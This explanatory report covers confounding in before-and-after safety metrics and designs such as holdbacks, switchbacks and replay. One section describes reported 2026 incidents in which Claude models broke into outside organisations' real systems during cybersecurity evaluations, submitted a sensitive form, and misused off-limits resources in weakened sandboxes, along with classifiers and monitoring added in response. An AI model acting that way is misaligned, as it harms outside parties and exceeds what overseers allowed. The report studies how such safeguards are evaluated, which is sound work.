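# Confounding in before-and-after safety metrics when staff and the evaluated population change together

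## What a before-and-after safety metric can and cannot show

A before-and-after comparison is the simplest way to judge whether a safety measure works. Evaluators compute a number before the measure starts and again some time afterwards, then credit the measure with the difference. Hospitals have judged infection-control programmes this way, and state governments have judged crackdowns on speeding. A company that adds a safeguard to a chatbot can do the same with the share of conversations that reviewers judge unsafe. The comparison takes little effort, and often nothing better is available, but the measure is seldom the only thing that changed between the two dates.

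In this report, the intervention is the safety measure being evaluated, such as a new safeguard, a training programme or a monitoring tool. The safety metric is the number that evaluators compare before and after the intervention. They compute it from cases, which may be conversations, patients, tasks or incidents, and the evaluated population is all the cases used to compute it in a given period. Some kinds of case are harder, meaning they go wrong more often, and the case mix is the proportion of harder and easier cases in the evaluated population. Confounding occurs when the intervention's effect is mixed with the effect of something else that changed at the same time.

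Shadish, Cook and Campbell (2002), in *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Generalized Causal Inference*, define an effect as the difference between what happened to people who received a treatment and what would have happened to those same people had they simultaneously not received it. Nobody can observe the second outcome, which is called the counterfactual. Their example is phenylketonuria, an inherited enzyme deficiency that causes intellectual disability unless the infant starts a restricted diet early. Even if it were ethical to keep infants off the diet for three months and then start it, measurements from those three months would be a poor stand-in for how the same infants would have fared later without the diet, because by then they would be older and already permanently harmed.

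For a safety metric, the counterfactual is the value the metric would have had in the later period without the intervention. A before-and-after comparison uses the earlier value as a substitute. *How to study improvement interventions* (Portela, Pronovost and colleagues, 2015) explains that, in healthcare, a study with no comparison group relies on the assumption that any difference between the two measurements is due to the intervention. The paper adds that such a study does not account for secular trends, which are changes that were already under way.

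After a record year for road deaths in 1955, Governor Abraham Ribicoff of Connecticut began an unusually severe crackdown on speeding. Deaths fell from 324 in 1955 to 284 in 1956, and Ribicoff announced that the state had saved 40 lives. In *Reforms as Experiments*, Campbell (1969) considered other explanations for the fall. The weather in 1956 might have been drier, or more drivers might have been using seat belts. Yearly deaths also varied widely, and had twice risen by more than 40 in the preceding few years. The two totals showed that 40 fewer people had died, but not how many would have died in 1956 without the crackdown. Campbell eventually credited the crackdown with some effect, but he needed several more years of data and records from neighbouring states to do so.

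### Operators and graders

Staff can change a safety metric in two ways. Operators, such as a nurse who inserts a catheter or a moderator who cuts off a dangerous conversation, run or apply the intervention, so how well they do it affects what happens to the cases. Graders, who may be people or AI models, detect, score or report the outcomes. A more lenient grader lowers the number of conversations recorded as unsafe without changing the conversations themselves.

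Campbell gives a good example of the second route. When Orlando Wilson reorganised the Chicago police, the number of reported larcenies under $50 jumped. Wilson had predicted this because he was also reforming how the police kept records, so the jump didn't necessarily mean that thefts had increased. Campbell found the earlier records suspicious because they lacked the expected upward trend. Reported homicides hardly changed, probably because an officer can leave a small theft out of the records far more easily than a killing.

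Campbell worried more broadly about the "new broom", an incoming manager who changes policy and record keeping together, so that nobody can tell afterwards which change moved the number. In *Getting the Crime Rate Down*, Seidman and Couzens take up his warning and argue that police statistics do not adequately measure the amount of crime and are affected by the act of measuring.

Patrol officers both deter thefts and write the theft reports. Similarly, a safety team may step into risky conversations and later log the incidents. If a company replaces that team, it changes both the outcomes and how they are recorded at the same time.

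### A chatbot company changes three things

Suppose a chatbot company adds a safeguard, replaces its graders and opens a free tier in the same quarter. Its safety metric is the share of sampled conversations that the graders mark unsafe. The graders score 5,000 conversations from before the changes and 5,000 from after, and the company sorts the conversations into routine and high-risk ones.

| Kind of conversation | Share before | Graded unsafe before | Share after | Graded unsafe after |
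|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 60% | 2% | 80% | 1.5% |
| High-risk | 40% | 12% | 20% | 9% |
| All | 100% | 6.0% | 100% | 3.0% |

The overall rates are weighted averages. The rate before was 0.60 × 2% + 0.40 × 12% = 6.0%, or 300 unsafe conversations in the sample. The rate after was half that, 0.80 × 1.5% + 0.20 × 9% = 3.0%, or 150 unsafe conversations.

If the company sampled conversations at random and the conversations were independent of one another, sampling luck is not a plausible explanation for the fall. The standard error of the difference is the square root of (0.06 × 0.94 / 5,000 + 0.03 × 0.97 / 5,000), which is about 0.41 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of about 0.8 points, so the 95% interval for the fall runs from roughly 2.2 to 3.8 points, well above zero.

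The interval shows only how much the result would vary if the company drew new samples from the same two periods and the same graders scored them in the same way. It does not show whether the safeguard caused the fall. A larger sample would measure the size of the fall more precisely but would not identify its cause. With 500,000 graded conversations per period, for example, the interval would shrink to about 2.9 to 3.1 points. Campbell made the same point about significance tests, which address only the threat he called instability. He counted it as at best one of some fifteen ways a conclusion can go wrong.

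The company can claim that its graders marked a smaller share of conversations unsafe in the second period than in the first. It cannot yet claim that the conversations became safer, because different people did the grading. It also cannot claim that fewer unsafe conversations took place, because the metric is a rate. If the free tier tripled the traffic, a drop from 6% to 3% would still mean 50% more unsafe conversations.

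### One difference, three unknowns

The company wants to know how much of the fall it owes to the safeguard. The observed change has three candidate sources:

observed change = intervention effect + staff effect + population effect

In this example, the left-hand side is −3.0 points. The staff effect comes entirely from graders. If the operators had also changed, it would include their influence on the outcomes.

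The equation can be made exact. Write M(safeguard, graders, population) for the value of the metric under a given combination of old and new. The company observed M(old, old, old) = 6.0% and M(new, new, new) = 3.0%. Making the changes one at a time splits the difference into three steps:

- population effect = M(old, old, new) − M(old, old, old)
- staff effect = M(old, new, new) − M(old, old, new)
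- intervention effect = M(new, new, new) − M(old, new, new)

The three lines add up to the observed change whatever the intermediate values are, because those values cancel. The last line contains the counterfactual, M(old, new, new), which is the metric with no safeguard but with the new graders and the free tier in place. The company never ran its chatbot under those conditions, or under the conditions for M(old, old, new). Two of the four values in the calculation are therefore missing, and infinitely many combinations of the three effects would add up to the same observed change.

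The fall in the overall rate from 6.0% to 3.0% cannot show how much each of the three changes contributed. The safeguard might account for all 3.0 points, with the other two changes having no effect. Or the safeguard might have done nothing, while the new graders lowered the rate by 1 point by being more lenient and the new users lowered it by 2 by asking easier questions. The safeguard might even have raised the rate by 1 point, while the changes in graders and users lowered it by 2 points each. The separate rates for routine and high-risk conversations do contain some information about the population effect, which case-mix arithmetic can extract.

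When the change in a metric is split into a sum of separate effects, the size of each effect can depend on the order in which they are calculated. If the safeguard works mainly on high-risk conversations, it has a larger effect in the old population, where those are 40% of the total, than in the new one, where they are 20%. The size of the intervention effect therefore depends on which population is used to calculate it. The sum may also leave out sources of change. An update to the underlying model in the same quarter, for example, would add a fourth unknown to the same single equation.

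A comparison in which one thing changes and the others stay the same is more helpful. For example, the new graders could score a batch of old conversations. Such comparisons rarely arise without planning, because companies have good reasons to make these changes together. A company about to open its product to the general public has reason to add a safeguard, expand its grading capacity and launch a free tier within the same few weeks.

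### The classic threats to validity

Evaluators in education and social science faced this problem long ago and named the rival explanations. Most still use a list that goes back to Campbell and Stanley's *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research* (1963). *Applying the Taxonomy of Validity Threats from Mainstream Research Design* (Petursdottir and Carr, 2018) traces the list through to its most recent update, by Shadish and colleagues in 2002. Campbell and Stanley introduced the before-and-after comparison of a single group as a "bad example", worth using only when nothing better is possible. They listed eight threats to internal validity, which is whether the treatment made a difference in the particular instance studied. Five of the eight matter most for a safety metric.

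"History" is any event other than the intervention that occurs between the two measurements and could have caused the change. In a 1940 classroom study, students read Nazi propaganda and their attitudes shifted. France fell during the same period, and Campbell and Stanley think that news was a more likely cause than the propaganda.

Maturation means changes within the people under study that happen over time regardless of events. They grow older, get tired or recover, and evaluators may credit a remedial programme with a recovery that would have happened anyway.

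Instrumentation is a change in the measuring instrument, or in the observers or scorers. It can happen without staff turnover, since the same observers may be more skilled or more blasé the second time.

Selection is a difference in the makeup of the groups being compared. Regression to the mean is the tendency of a group or period chosen for its extreme score to score closer to the average next time, even if nobody intervenes. Ribicoff's crackdown followed a record year, so some fall was likely even without it. Similarly, when a company rushes out a safeguard after its worst quarter, some of the improvement that follows may be regression to the mean.

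(The other three threats are testing, where taking a test once alters the second score; experimental mortality, where people drop out; and combinations of selection with maturation.)

Staff changes fall under more than one heading. New graders are a clear case of instrumentation, which Campbell and Stanley define to include changes in the scorers. New operators fit better under history, because their arrival is an event between the two measurements that alters the outcomes themselves. The growing experience of operators who stay is closer to maturation.

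A change in the evaluated population is a form of selection bias, though this is easy to miss. *Threats to Validity*, a James Madison University handout on evaluation methods, marks selection bias as not applicable to a plain pretest and posttest. That is right when the same students take both tests. But a chatbot's metric comes from whoever was using the chatbot in each period, so it resembles another of Campbell and Stanley's designs, in which researchers draw one random sample from a large population before the intervention and a separate one after it. Campbell and Stanley judged this design not inherently strong, and two of their reasons apply to the chatbot company almost unchanged. If a few interviewers conduct the first round and a few others the second, differences between the interviewers mix with the effect of the intervention. Over a long enough gap, the make-up of the population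 can also shift.

A before-and-after comparison can still be useful. Campbell thought a rival explanation counts against a result only if it is plausible, not merely conceivable. Shadish, Cook and Campbell (2002), in *Quasi-Experiments*, describe a case with hardly any plausible rivals. In March 1974 the telephone company Cincinnati Bell began to charge 20 cents for each call to local directory assistance, and the number of calls, which had been high for many years, dropped immediately and sharply. They argue that selection is implausible in this case, provided that the population of callers did not change in some unusual way in the months around the new charge. The chatbot company cannot meet that condition, because it opened a free tier in the same quarter that it introduced the safeguard.

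## Recording what changed and choosing the effect to estimate

Evaluators should write down what changed before anyone interprets the metric, because somebody who already knows that the unsafe rate has halved will look hardest for changes that fit a preferred explanation. The record should include small changes, such as a reworded guideline for graders or a new way of sampling conversations, which are harder to remember than large ones such as a new free tier.

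### The change log

The log has one line for each change, with the date it took effect, the cases it affected and the reason for it. Evaluators check for changes under six headings: the intervention itself, operators, graders, the evaluated population, definitions (what counts as an unsafe conversation or an incident) and reporting rules (who has to report, how soon, and what becomes public). If they find no change under a heading, they record that too, because a blank could also mean that nobody checked.

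Changes in reporting rules are easy to overlook. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) lists cases in which Claude AI models did things they should not have, such as submitting a sensitive form on a real website. Anthropic rated these cases as much less severe than the incidents it had reported earlier that year, and published them as part of an effort to report more often. The count of published incidents will rise after such a change, even if Claude behaves as before.

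Each incident record needs both the date the incident happened and the date somebody found it. On 23 July 2026 Anthropic began to search the transcripts of its cybersecurity evaluations, which test how well a model can break into computer systems. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the search covered 141,006 runs and found three incidents in which Claude had broken into the real systems of outside organisations. The earliest dated from April. Anthropic later found a fourth, from January, and then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts without finding another as severe. All four incidents were discovered in the second half of the year, but at least two of them happened in the first half.

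### Drawing the diagram

A causal diagram is a sketch in which an arrow from A to B means that A affects B. The reasons in the log supply the arrows between one change and another. Suppose the chatbot company's log shows that managers decided to open the product to the public, and made all three changes because of that decision:

- launch decision → safeguard → unsafe conversations → recorded rate
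- launch decision → free tier → case mix → unsafe conversations → recorded rate
- launch decision → new graders → recorded rate

The safeguard affects the recorded rate only along the top line. The free tier and the new graders affect it through separate paths, so they are confounders, and an evaluator has to remove their influence to estimate the safeguard's effect.

Now suppose that the company never opened a free tier. Its safeguard refuses many risky requests, and the people who used to make them give up and leave. The share of high-risk conversations falls just as it did before, but for a different reason:

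- safeguard → fewer high-risk users → fewer unsafe conversations → recorded rate

The case mix is now a mediator, meaning a step on the path by which the safeguard has its effect. Those users leaving is part of the safeguard's total effect on the company's metric. (Whether anyone is safer if they move to another chatbot is a separate question.) An evaluator who adjusts both periods to the same case mix removes that part of the effect and makes the safeguard look weaker than it was.

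The rates for routine and high-risk conversations could be identical in both stories. Evaluators therefore can't tell from those rates, however they analyze them, whether to adjust for the case mix. They have to find out why the mix changed.

Staff changes raise the same issue. If a monitoring tool is so tiresome that experienced moderators resign, the loss of their skill is an effect of the tool, and a comparison that holds experience fixed would hide it. If they resigned because a competitor opened an office nearby, their departure is a confounder. The dates in the log can help if they include when the company announced the tool, because a moderator who gave notice before anyone had heard of the tool did not leave because of it. Often some moderators left for one reason and some for the other, and the evaluator can only report the result both ways, treating the departures first as an effect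 of the tool and then as a confounder.

Grader changes, by contrast, affect only the recorded rate. Evaluators who care about what happened to the cases should exclude the effect of these changes from the estimate, even if the company hired the new graders as part of introducing the tool.

### Three effects to choose from

An estimand is the exact effect an evaluator wants to estimate, which the evaluator states before choosing a method. Suppose a company gives its moderators a tool that flags dangerous conversations, brings in more experienced moderators, and loses some of its high-risk users. The same graders score everything. The rates below are invented and all refer to the same month after the changes. In practice the company would observe only the last row.

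| Tool | Moderators | Users | Unsafe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Old | Old | 6.0% |
| No | New | Old | 4.5% |
| Yes | New | Old | 4.0% |
| Yes | New | New | 3.0% |

An evaluator could reasonably report any of these effects:

- **The effect of the whole package** is 3.0% − 6.0% = −3.0 points. It compares everything that the company introduced with none of it.
- **The effect of the tool with staff held fixed** is 4.0% − 4.5% = −0.5 points, for the new moderators and the old users.
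- **The effect on a fixed population** is 4.0% − 6.0% = −2.0 points. It covers the tool and the moderators together, with the users the company had before.

An estimand with "staff held fixed" is incomplete until the evaluator names the staff, because the tool might do more for the old moderators, who catch less on their own. The package effect needs a written list of the changes the package includes. The high-risk users' departure belongs in the package if they left because the tool kept interrupting them, but not if they left because of an unrelated price rise, in which case the effect to report is −2.0 points. The package effect can also differ from the observed change if anything outside the package moved the rate.

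A manager may argue that only the package's effect on user safety matters, because the company introduced the tool and the moderators together and intends to keep them together. The manager is right if the company is deciding whether to keep both or drop both. The package effect is also the easiest to estimate, since it doesn't require separating the tool's effect from the moderators'.

But managers usually face other decisions too. Next year's budget may cover the tool or the experienced moderators but not both, or another team may want to copy the tool without hiring anyone. On the invented figures, that team could expect an improvement of about half a point, and only if its moderators and users resembled the ones here. Someone who knew only the package effect would wrongly predict three points. A company that expects such questions can prepare by setting up a holdback group, a randomly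 chosen part of the population that goes without the tool for a time.

### Unlocking an acute psychiatric ward

Beaglehole, Beveridge and colleagues (2017), in *Unlocking an acute psychiatric ward*, studied a hospital service in Christchurch, New Zealand, that faced all of these difficulties. In mid-2013 the service went from two locked wards and two mostly unlocked wards to four that were largely unlocked except at night. The study compared monthly records for the 18 months before and the 18 months after, excluding June and July 2013, during the changeover.

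Time in seclusion, which staff used as a last resort against actual or imminent violence, fell by 53%, from 391.5 to 185.2 hours a month. Unauthorised absences rose by 58%, from 16.9 to 26.7 a month. Violent incidents rose by 8%, which could easily be due to chance.

The service unlocked its wards in 2013, but the number of nurses routinely on the roster also rose from 27 to 34, and a drive to reduce seclusion had been running since 2010. That drive began in response to national and international initiatives, so the later unlocking can't have caused it. Both served the aim of less restrictive care, so the drive is a confounder for the seclusion figures. Because it was already under way throughout the "before" period, it explains the fall in seclusion only if its influence was still growing. Beaglehole and colleagues think it likely that strategies already in place produced most of the fall.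 They allow that unlocking the wards on its own might even have increased seclusion.

The nurses are harder to classify, because the study doesn't give the reason for the increase. They are part of the package if the service added them because open wards need more watching, but a confounder if they would have come anyway. The gain of seven nurses may also overstate how many extra people were available on the wards. After the change, nurses for one-to-one supervision had to come from existing staff, unlike before, and nobody systematically recorded how often this happened.

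The study did include data on the evaluated population. Occupancy was largely stable, and the service transferred only 3 patients to the more secure forensic service before the change and 4 after it, so it had not improved its figures by sending difficult patients elsewhere. Admissions rose slightly, from 100.4 to 107.8 a month, but that can't account for the increase in absences, which was still about 47% per 100 admissions. However, none of these counts measures how ill the patients were.

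Beaglehole and colleagues cautiously endorse unlocking, particularly alongside other improvements to the service, and their judgement is about the combined changes. A hospital that plans to unlock its doors with the nurses it already has needs to know the effect with staffing held fixed, which the study can't estimate. Extra nurses would more plausibly prevent absences than cause them, so this hospital might see a rise of more than 58%. But nursing staff also fill in the absence forms, and a larger team may have recorded more of the absences that occurred.

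### Anthropic's changes in 2026

After the incidents it disclosed in July, Anthropic paused some of its work and added new controls. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported these pauses together with the reassignment of around 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy teams. The article gave no date for the reassignment, so a reader could easily conclude that it happened at the same time as the pauses.

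According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026), the engineers moved as part of a security effort that began in early April, and most teams had met the conditions for returning to their old work by early summer. The log below lists the changes in order. In it, training environments are practice tasks on which a model learns by earning rewards, and a classifier is a program that sorts a model's actions into allowed and forbidden ones.

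| When (2026) | Change | Log heading |
|---|---|---|
| Early April | Security effort begins; about 150 engineers move, and some researchers switch to safeguards and security | Operators |
| April, for about a month | Freeze on changes to training environments while teams test and repair them | Intervention |
| By early summer | Most reassigned teams meet the conditions for return | Operators |
| 23 July | Transcript search begins; all cyber evaluations stop | Graders, population |
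| After the July incidents | Higher-risk training environments pause for several weeks | Population |
| By 31 August | Most training and the cyber evaluations resume; new classifiers block escape attempts; monitoring covers more internal use | Intervention, graders, population |
| October | Live internet access ends for all internal evaluations; outside reviewers gain employee-level access | Intervention, graders, population |

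The October entries come from Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* and Abdullahi's *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (2026). METR is an independent organisation that evaluates AI models.

Suppose Anthropic counted the incidents in which a model in testing or training gained unauthorised access to outside systems, and the monthly count fell between July and the autumn. The engineers' reassignment would be a poor explanation for the fall, because most of the teams had finished by early summer. It could matter more in a comparison of spring with autumn, since their security improvements could outlast the reassignment. Even then, it would have little effect on this metric, because the July incidents happened in an outside partner's test environment, and Anthropic acknowledges that its earlier containment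 and monitoring work had missed evaluations, especially those run by third parties.

The pauses could lower the count without any change in how the models behave, because fewer runs give fewer chances for an incident. Counting incidents per run would help, but some high-risk training environments were still on hold at the end of August, so the remaining runs were probably safer than the earlier ones. Anthropic told Axios that it had paused some training environments to gain time to deploy real-time monitoring and harden its sandboxes, the isolated spaces in which models run. By that account, the pauses are a temporary part of the package, so an effect measured while they lasted would be a bad guide to what happens once all the work resumes.

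The definition of an incident should state whether blocked attempts count, because the new classifiers block an action before it runs. Completed break-ins could fall to zero even if models attempted them as often as before. Wider monitoring tends to raise the number of incidents found, so a fall despite it would be more convincing than a fall under the old monitoring.

The October cutoff also complicates the comparison, because a model without live internet access has little chance of reaching an outside company's systems. A fall from then on could therefore be a real effect of the package without being evidence about the classifiers or the models. If the fall lasted after Anthropic had restored the earlier volume and kinds of work, including internet access, and searched the transcripts at least as thoroughly, it would be some evidence for the package as a whole, though not for any one part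 of it.

It would also need many runs. The July search found three incidents in 141,006 runs. At that rate, a month with 20,000 similar runs would average 0.43 incidents. If incidents occur independently, about 65% of such months would have none, even if nothing had improved.

Anthropic can estimate the effect on a fixed population more directly by giving different models the same tasks. It built a simulated version of the most serious July incident. Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. A later test called Siren placed six models in deliberately weakened sandboxes. Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 misused off-limits resources in 25.8% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 12.7%, and the latest models in between 0.6% and 1.6%.

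A change in the cases can't explain those differences. But the tests compare whole models, which differ in many ways besides any single safety measure. Anthropic looked for the origin of Mythos 5's biased reasoning and found no definitive root cause. The Siren rates also aren't estimates of how often models do such things in everyday use.

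## Planning a rollout that separates the causes

The chatbot company's safeguard, graders and users each have an old and a new state, so the company could in principle measure its unsafe rate under 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations. A plain before-and-after comparison covers two of them, shown in the top and bottom rows below. The rates in the other six rows are invented.

| Safeguard | Graders | Users | Unsafe rate |
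|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Old | Old | 6.0% (observed) |
| On | Old | Old | 5.0% |
| Off | New | Old | 5.4% |
| Off | Old | New | 4.0% |
| On | New | Old | 4.5% |
| On | Old | New | 3.3% |
| Off | New | New | 3.6% |
| On | New | New | 3.0% (observed) |

### How many cells are enough

If each change moves the rate by a fixed number of points regardless of the other two, the evaluator has four unknowns (the starting rate and the three effects), which four measurements can determine. The top four rows would be enough, because the first gives the starting rate and each of the next three differs from it by only one change. Subtracting the starting rate from each of those three rates gives an effect of −1.0 point for the safeguard, −0.6 for the graders and −2.0 for the users.

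Measuring four cells won't separate the safeguard's effect from the graders' effect if the company only ever switches on the safeguard together with the new graders. It could test the old graders without the safeguard and the new graders with it, each on both kinds of user, but no amount of data from those four cells would show how much of a change came from the safeguard and how much from the graders.

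The effects in this table don't add. They sum to −3.6 points, which predicts a final rate of 2.4%, but the company measured 3.0%. As before, the safeguard has less to prevent among the new users. When effects can depend on one another, the company needs eight cells to estimate eight unknowns: the starting rate, three separate effects, three adjustments for pairs of changes and one for all three together. *Data-Driven Switchback Experiments* (2024) therefore states additivity as a condition when a platform tests one intervention while others are running.

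The simple version sometimes works on a different scale, such as ratios. In the invented example, the safeguard always cuts the unsafe rate by a sixth, the new graders by a tenth and the new users by a third, which gives 6.0% × 5/6 × 9/10 × 2/3 = 3.0%. An evaluator who worked with ratios would have needed only four cells. Nobody knows in advance which scale will fit, so it is worth measuring at least a fifth cell as a check.

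Most companies need only the bottom two rows to find out whether the safeguard is helping now. The upper of the two has the safeguard off but the new graders and users in place. Its rate, 3.6%, is the missing counterfactual, so the safeguard's effect is −0.6 percentage points. Companies should measure both rows in the same weeks so that other events can't explain the difference.

### A randomised holdback group

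The most direct way to measure the safeguard's effect is to leave it off for a randomly chosen tenth of users for, say, two months. The same graders score conversations from both groups without knowing which is which. Because users are assigned at random, new users, lenient graders and outside events should affect both groups alike. The comparison doesn't show how much of the rest of the original fall came from the change in graders and how much from the change in users.

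A holdback group also needs a large sample. For an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 3.6% to 3.0% at the usual 5% significance level, the company needs about 7.84 × (0.036 × 0.964 + 0.030 × 0.970) / 0.006², or 13,900 graded conversations in each group. The 5,000 per period that were enough for the before-and-after comparison would probably be too few to detect a drop this small. Conversations by the same user also tend to resemble one another, which increases the number needed.

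*Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026) reports two randomised trials on the neighbourhood social network Nextdoor. In each, a filter hid offensive content from half of 100,000 users. In the 2022 trial, the filtered users averaged 23.4 sessions in the 30 days before they entered the trial and 25.3 in the 30 days after, a rise of 8%. The unfiltered users went from 23.0 to 25.0, a rise of 9%. Without that comparison group, Nextdoor could have wrongly credited the filter with the 8% rise. Sessions rose in both groups partly because people entered the trial by visiting the site, so everyone was active on the day the "after" period began.

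That filter acted only after a member reported a comment, and it cut views of offensive comments by only 12%. In the second trial, which began in November 2023, Nextdoor scored posts almost as soon as they appeared, and views of offensive posts fell by 95%. Users still did not write detectably fewer offensive posts or comments. This null result is weaker evidence than the trial's size suggests, because very few users write offensive comments. By the trial's own sensitivity figure, the smallest change it could reliably detect was about 0.001 offensive comments per user. That is roughly half the average, so the trial could easily have missed a fall of a quarter.

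An older trial on Twitter did find a change in behaviour. In *Reconsidering Tweets*, Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico (2021) randomised 219,052 users who were about to post an offensive reply, and showed half of them a prompt asking whether they wanted to review it first. Over six weeks, the prompted users sent an average of 5.80 offensive replies each, against 6.20 in the control group, a reduction of 6.4%. Users became less likely to revise or cancel a reply each time they saw the prompt again, so a short trial may overstate the lasting effect. The trial also used the same algorithm to select replies for the prompt and to count offensive replies afterwards. If some users reworded an insult just enough to avoid detection, the metric improved without the conversation becoming any kinder.

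Holdback groups fail when the intervention also affects the control group. If users who see the prompt write calmer replies, the people they argue with may calm down too, including those in the control group, and the measured effect shrinks. Keeping the treated group small limits this spillover. In *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025), a platform reduced toxic recommendations for only 1% of its users, too few to change the incentives of people who post. For the same reason, the trial is a poor guide to a full rollout, in which those people might well react.

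Users can also leave the platform. In that experiment, the treated users with the strongest taste for toxic content were more likely to quit, so comparing only the users who stayed would set a milder treated group against an unchanged control group. An evaluator can avoid this by dividing each group's unsafe conversations by the number of users originally assigned to it, including those who left.

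### A staggered start in random order

A training programme for moderators affects a whole office, so the company can't randomise individual users, but it can randomise the order in which offices start. In a stepped-wedge trial, every site starts without the intervention and switches to it at a randomly assigned time. *Design and analysis of stepped wedge cluster randomized trials* (Hussey and Hughes, 2007) describes a plan for 24 county health districts in Washington State that were about to let patients with chlamydia or gonorrhoea take medicine to their sexual partners. Six districts would start every six months, with surveys in every district in every period.

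Their model writes the expected rate at site i in period j as

μ + αᵢ + βⱼ + θXᵢⱼ

Here μ is the general level, αᵢ is the effect specific to site i, βⱼ is the effect of period j common to all sites, θ is the effect of the intervention, and Xᵢⱼ is 1 if site i has the intervention by period j and 0 otherwise. A company-wide change of graders goes into βⱼ because it affects offices with and without the training alike. But if every office also replaces its moderators in the week its training arrives, θ measures the combined effect of both changes, so the company has to schedule staff changes separately from the training.

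Averaging each site's change from before to after its own start mixes the intervention's effect with any trend over time. With five periods, as in Washington, the "after" periods at any site come on average 2.5 periods later than the "before" ones. If the rate was already falling by 0.2 points per period, an intervention with no effect would appear to lower it by 0.5 points. Hemming, Taljaard and Forbes (2017), in *Analysis of cluster randomised stepped wedge trials with repeated cross-sectional samples*, say that a significant number of published trials have major shortcomings, including failure to adjust for such trends.

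The design is slow, since the Washington schedule takes more than two years, and it works badly with few sites. Four offices that start one at a time have only 24 possible orders, so the results would fit the actual order best by chance one time in 24. With three offices, the chance is one in six. Hussey and Hughes also show that the trial loses power when an intervention takes several periods to reach its full effect, as training might.

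### Switching on and off

If users affect one another too much for a holdback group to work, a company can run a switchback experiment, in which it turns the safeguard on and off for everybody in randomly chosen blocks of time. The mix of staff and users changes slowly, so it is much the same in the "on" and "off" blocks, as long as the blocks don't coincide with shifts or weekends.

Switchbacks avoid spillover between users, but the effects of one block can carry over into the next. If the safeguard refuses a user's request on Monday, that user may not come back on Tuesday, when it is off. Hu and Wager (2022), in *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing*, analyze how carryover affects estimation error in systems where the influence of past conditions fades fairly quickly. Without carryover, the error shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/2), where T is the length of the experiment, so halving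 it takes four times as long. With carryover, the error in standard designs shrinks only in proportion to T^(−1/3), so halving it takes eight times as long. Discarding the data from just after each switch recovers most of the lost precision.

The experiment's power depends more on the number of switches than on the number of conversations. An experiment that switches daily for two weeks has 14 assignments, even with thousands of conversations each day. For this reason, *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* (2026) warns against judging such an experiment's power by its number of observations alone.

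One example of switching is a test of safety warnings on Ahmia, a search engine for sites on the anonymous Tor network. People who search Ahmia for child sexual abuse material see a warning with links to a self-help programme. *Warning Message Content Increases Help Seeking* (Ó Ciardha, Scanlan and colleagues, 2026) reports a 70-day test of new wordings in 2025. Ahmia showed one message each day, rotating through nine, and on every tenth day it chose among the nine at random for each search. The share of warnings that led to a click on a help link rose from 8.73% before the test to 15.67% during it.

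On the random days, however, a neutral message that only described the programme got 12.17%. Ahmia had redesigned the warning page when it introduced the new wordings. Ó Ciardha and colleagues treat the step from 8.73% to 12.17% as a tentative estimate of the redesign's contribution, which would be about half of the improvement. That estimate still relies on a before-and-after comparison, but the differences between messages on the random days do not. Comparisons between messages on the ordinary days are less reliable, because Ahmia rotated the messages in a fixed order, so any carryover from one day's message always affected the same next message.

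### Replaying stored cases

A company can also run the users' messages from 5,000 stored conversations through the system with and without the safeguard, and have the same graders score both sets of answers. The cases are identical, as in Anthropic's tests of several models on the same tasks, and no live user goes unprotected. This method takes computing time, and keeping old conversations creates a privacy risk.

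Replay requires that the old system is still available, and an unchanged product name doesn't guarantee that. A provider can change the filters, routing or instructions around a model while its name stays the same, as *the name is not the model* points out. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served* examined the public documentation of 13 providers and found none that let an outsider fully trace a published safety evaluation to the system users get.

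A worse problem is that replayed users can't react. Suppose the new safeguard refuses the second request in a conversation. The user's next stored message then replies to an answer the chatbot didn't give in the replay. A real user might have rephrased the request, given up or become angry. Replay is therefore most reliable up to the first answer that differs, and it can't show whether users learn to get around the safeguard.

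AI evaluations can carry this method much further than hospitals can, because a model doesn't remember the previous test. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, gave the same 2,617 test items to six models in four configurations, which makes 6 × 4 × 2,617 = 62,808 responses. One configuration was the bare model. The other three wrapped it in a scaffold, a program that organises its work:

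- a loop in which the model reasons and uses simple tools;
- a second copy of the model that criticises the first one's answer;
- "map-reduce", which splits a question into parts, answers each part separately and combines the results.

The items tested social bias, truthfulness, flattery of the user's opinions and needless refusal. Across all of them, bare models gave safe answers 75.9% of the time. Map-reduce lowered this to 68.6%, a drop of 7.3 points (95% interval 6.4 to 8.1). The other two scaffolds each lowered it by 0.8 points, within the two-point margin that Gringras had set in advance for practical equivalence.

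These averages hide the kind of interaction that makes four cells insufficient. On the flattery items, map-reduce made Claude Opus 4.6 score 16.8 points worse and Llama 4 score 18.8 points better. A company that tested only one of these models would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other.

Some of the 7.3-point drop could also come from a change in the test rather than in safety, though how much can't be determined from the study. Most of the items were multiple-choice questions, and the parts that map-reduce split them into usually lacked the answer options. Gringras found that changing the same items from multiple-choice to open questions, which also meant scoring them differently, moved the results by about 5 to 20 points, upwards on the safety tests.

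Gringras collected the responses in a fully crossed design, but he excluded 2,696 of them, so the data he analysed were not quite fully crossed. Most were excluded because the provider had answered 2,000 requests for Gemini 3 Pro with the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. The study also left out much of a real deployment, including live users who could rephrase a request or leave, moderators who could step in, and searches of outside sources. It did not test for dangerous abilities such as hacking.

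### An overlap between old and new staff

If the company keeps its old graders for one extra month, they and the new graders can score the same conversations without seeing each other's scores. Any difference between the two sets of scores then comes from the graders. Moderators are harder to compare because two of them can't handle the same live conversation. The company can instead randomly assign incoming conversations to old and new moderators, so that the two groups handle similar cases on average.

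An overlap means paying both teams for a month, and it has to be scheduled before the old staff leave. The comparison can mislead if the best of the old staff have already gone or the rest put in less effort during their notice period. New staff are still learning, so their performance in the first month may differ from their performance a year later. If the teams share an office, they may also pick up each other's habits.

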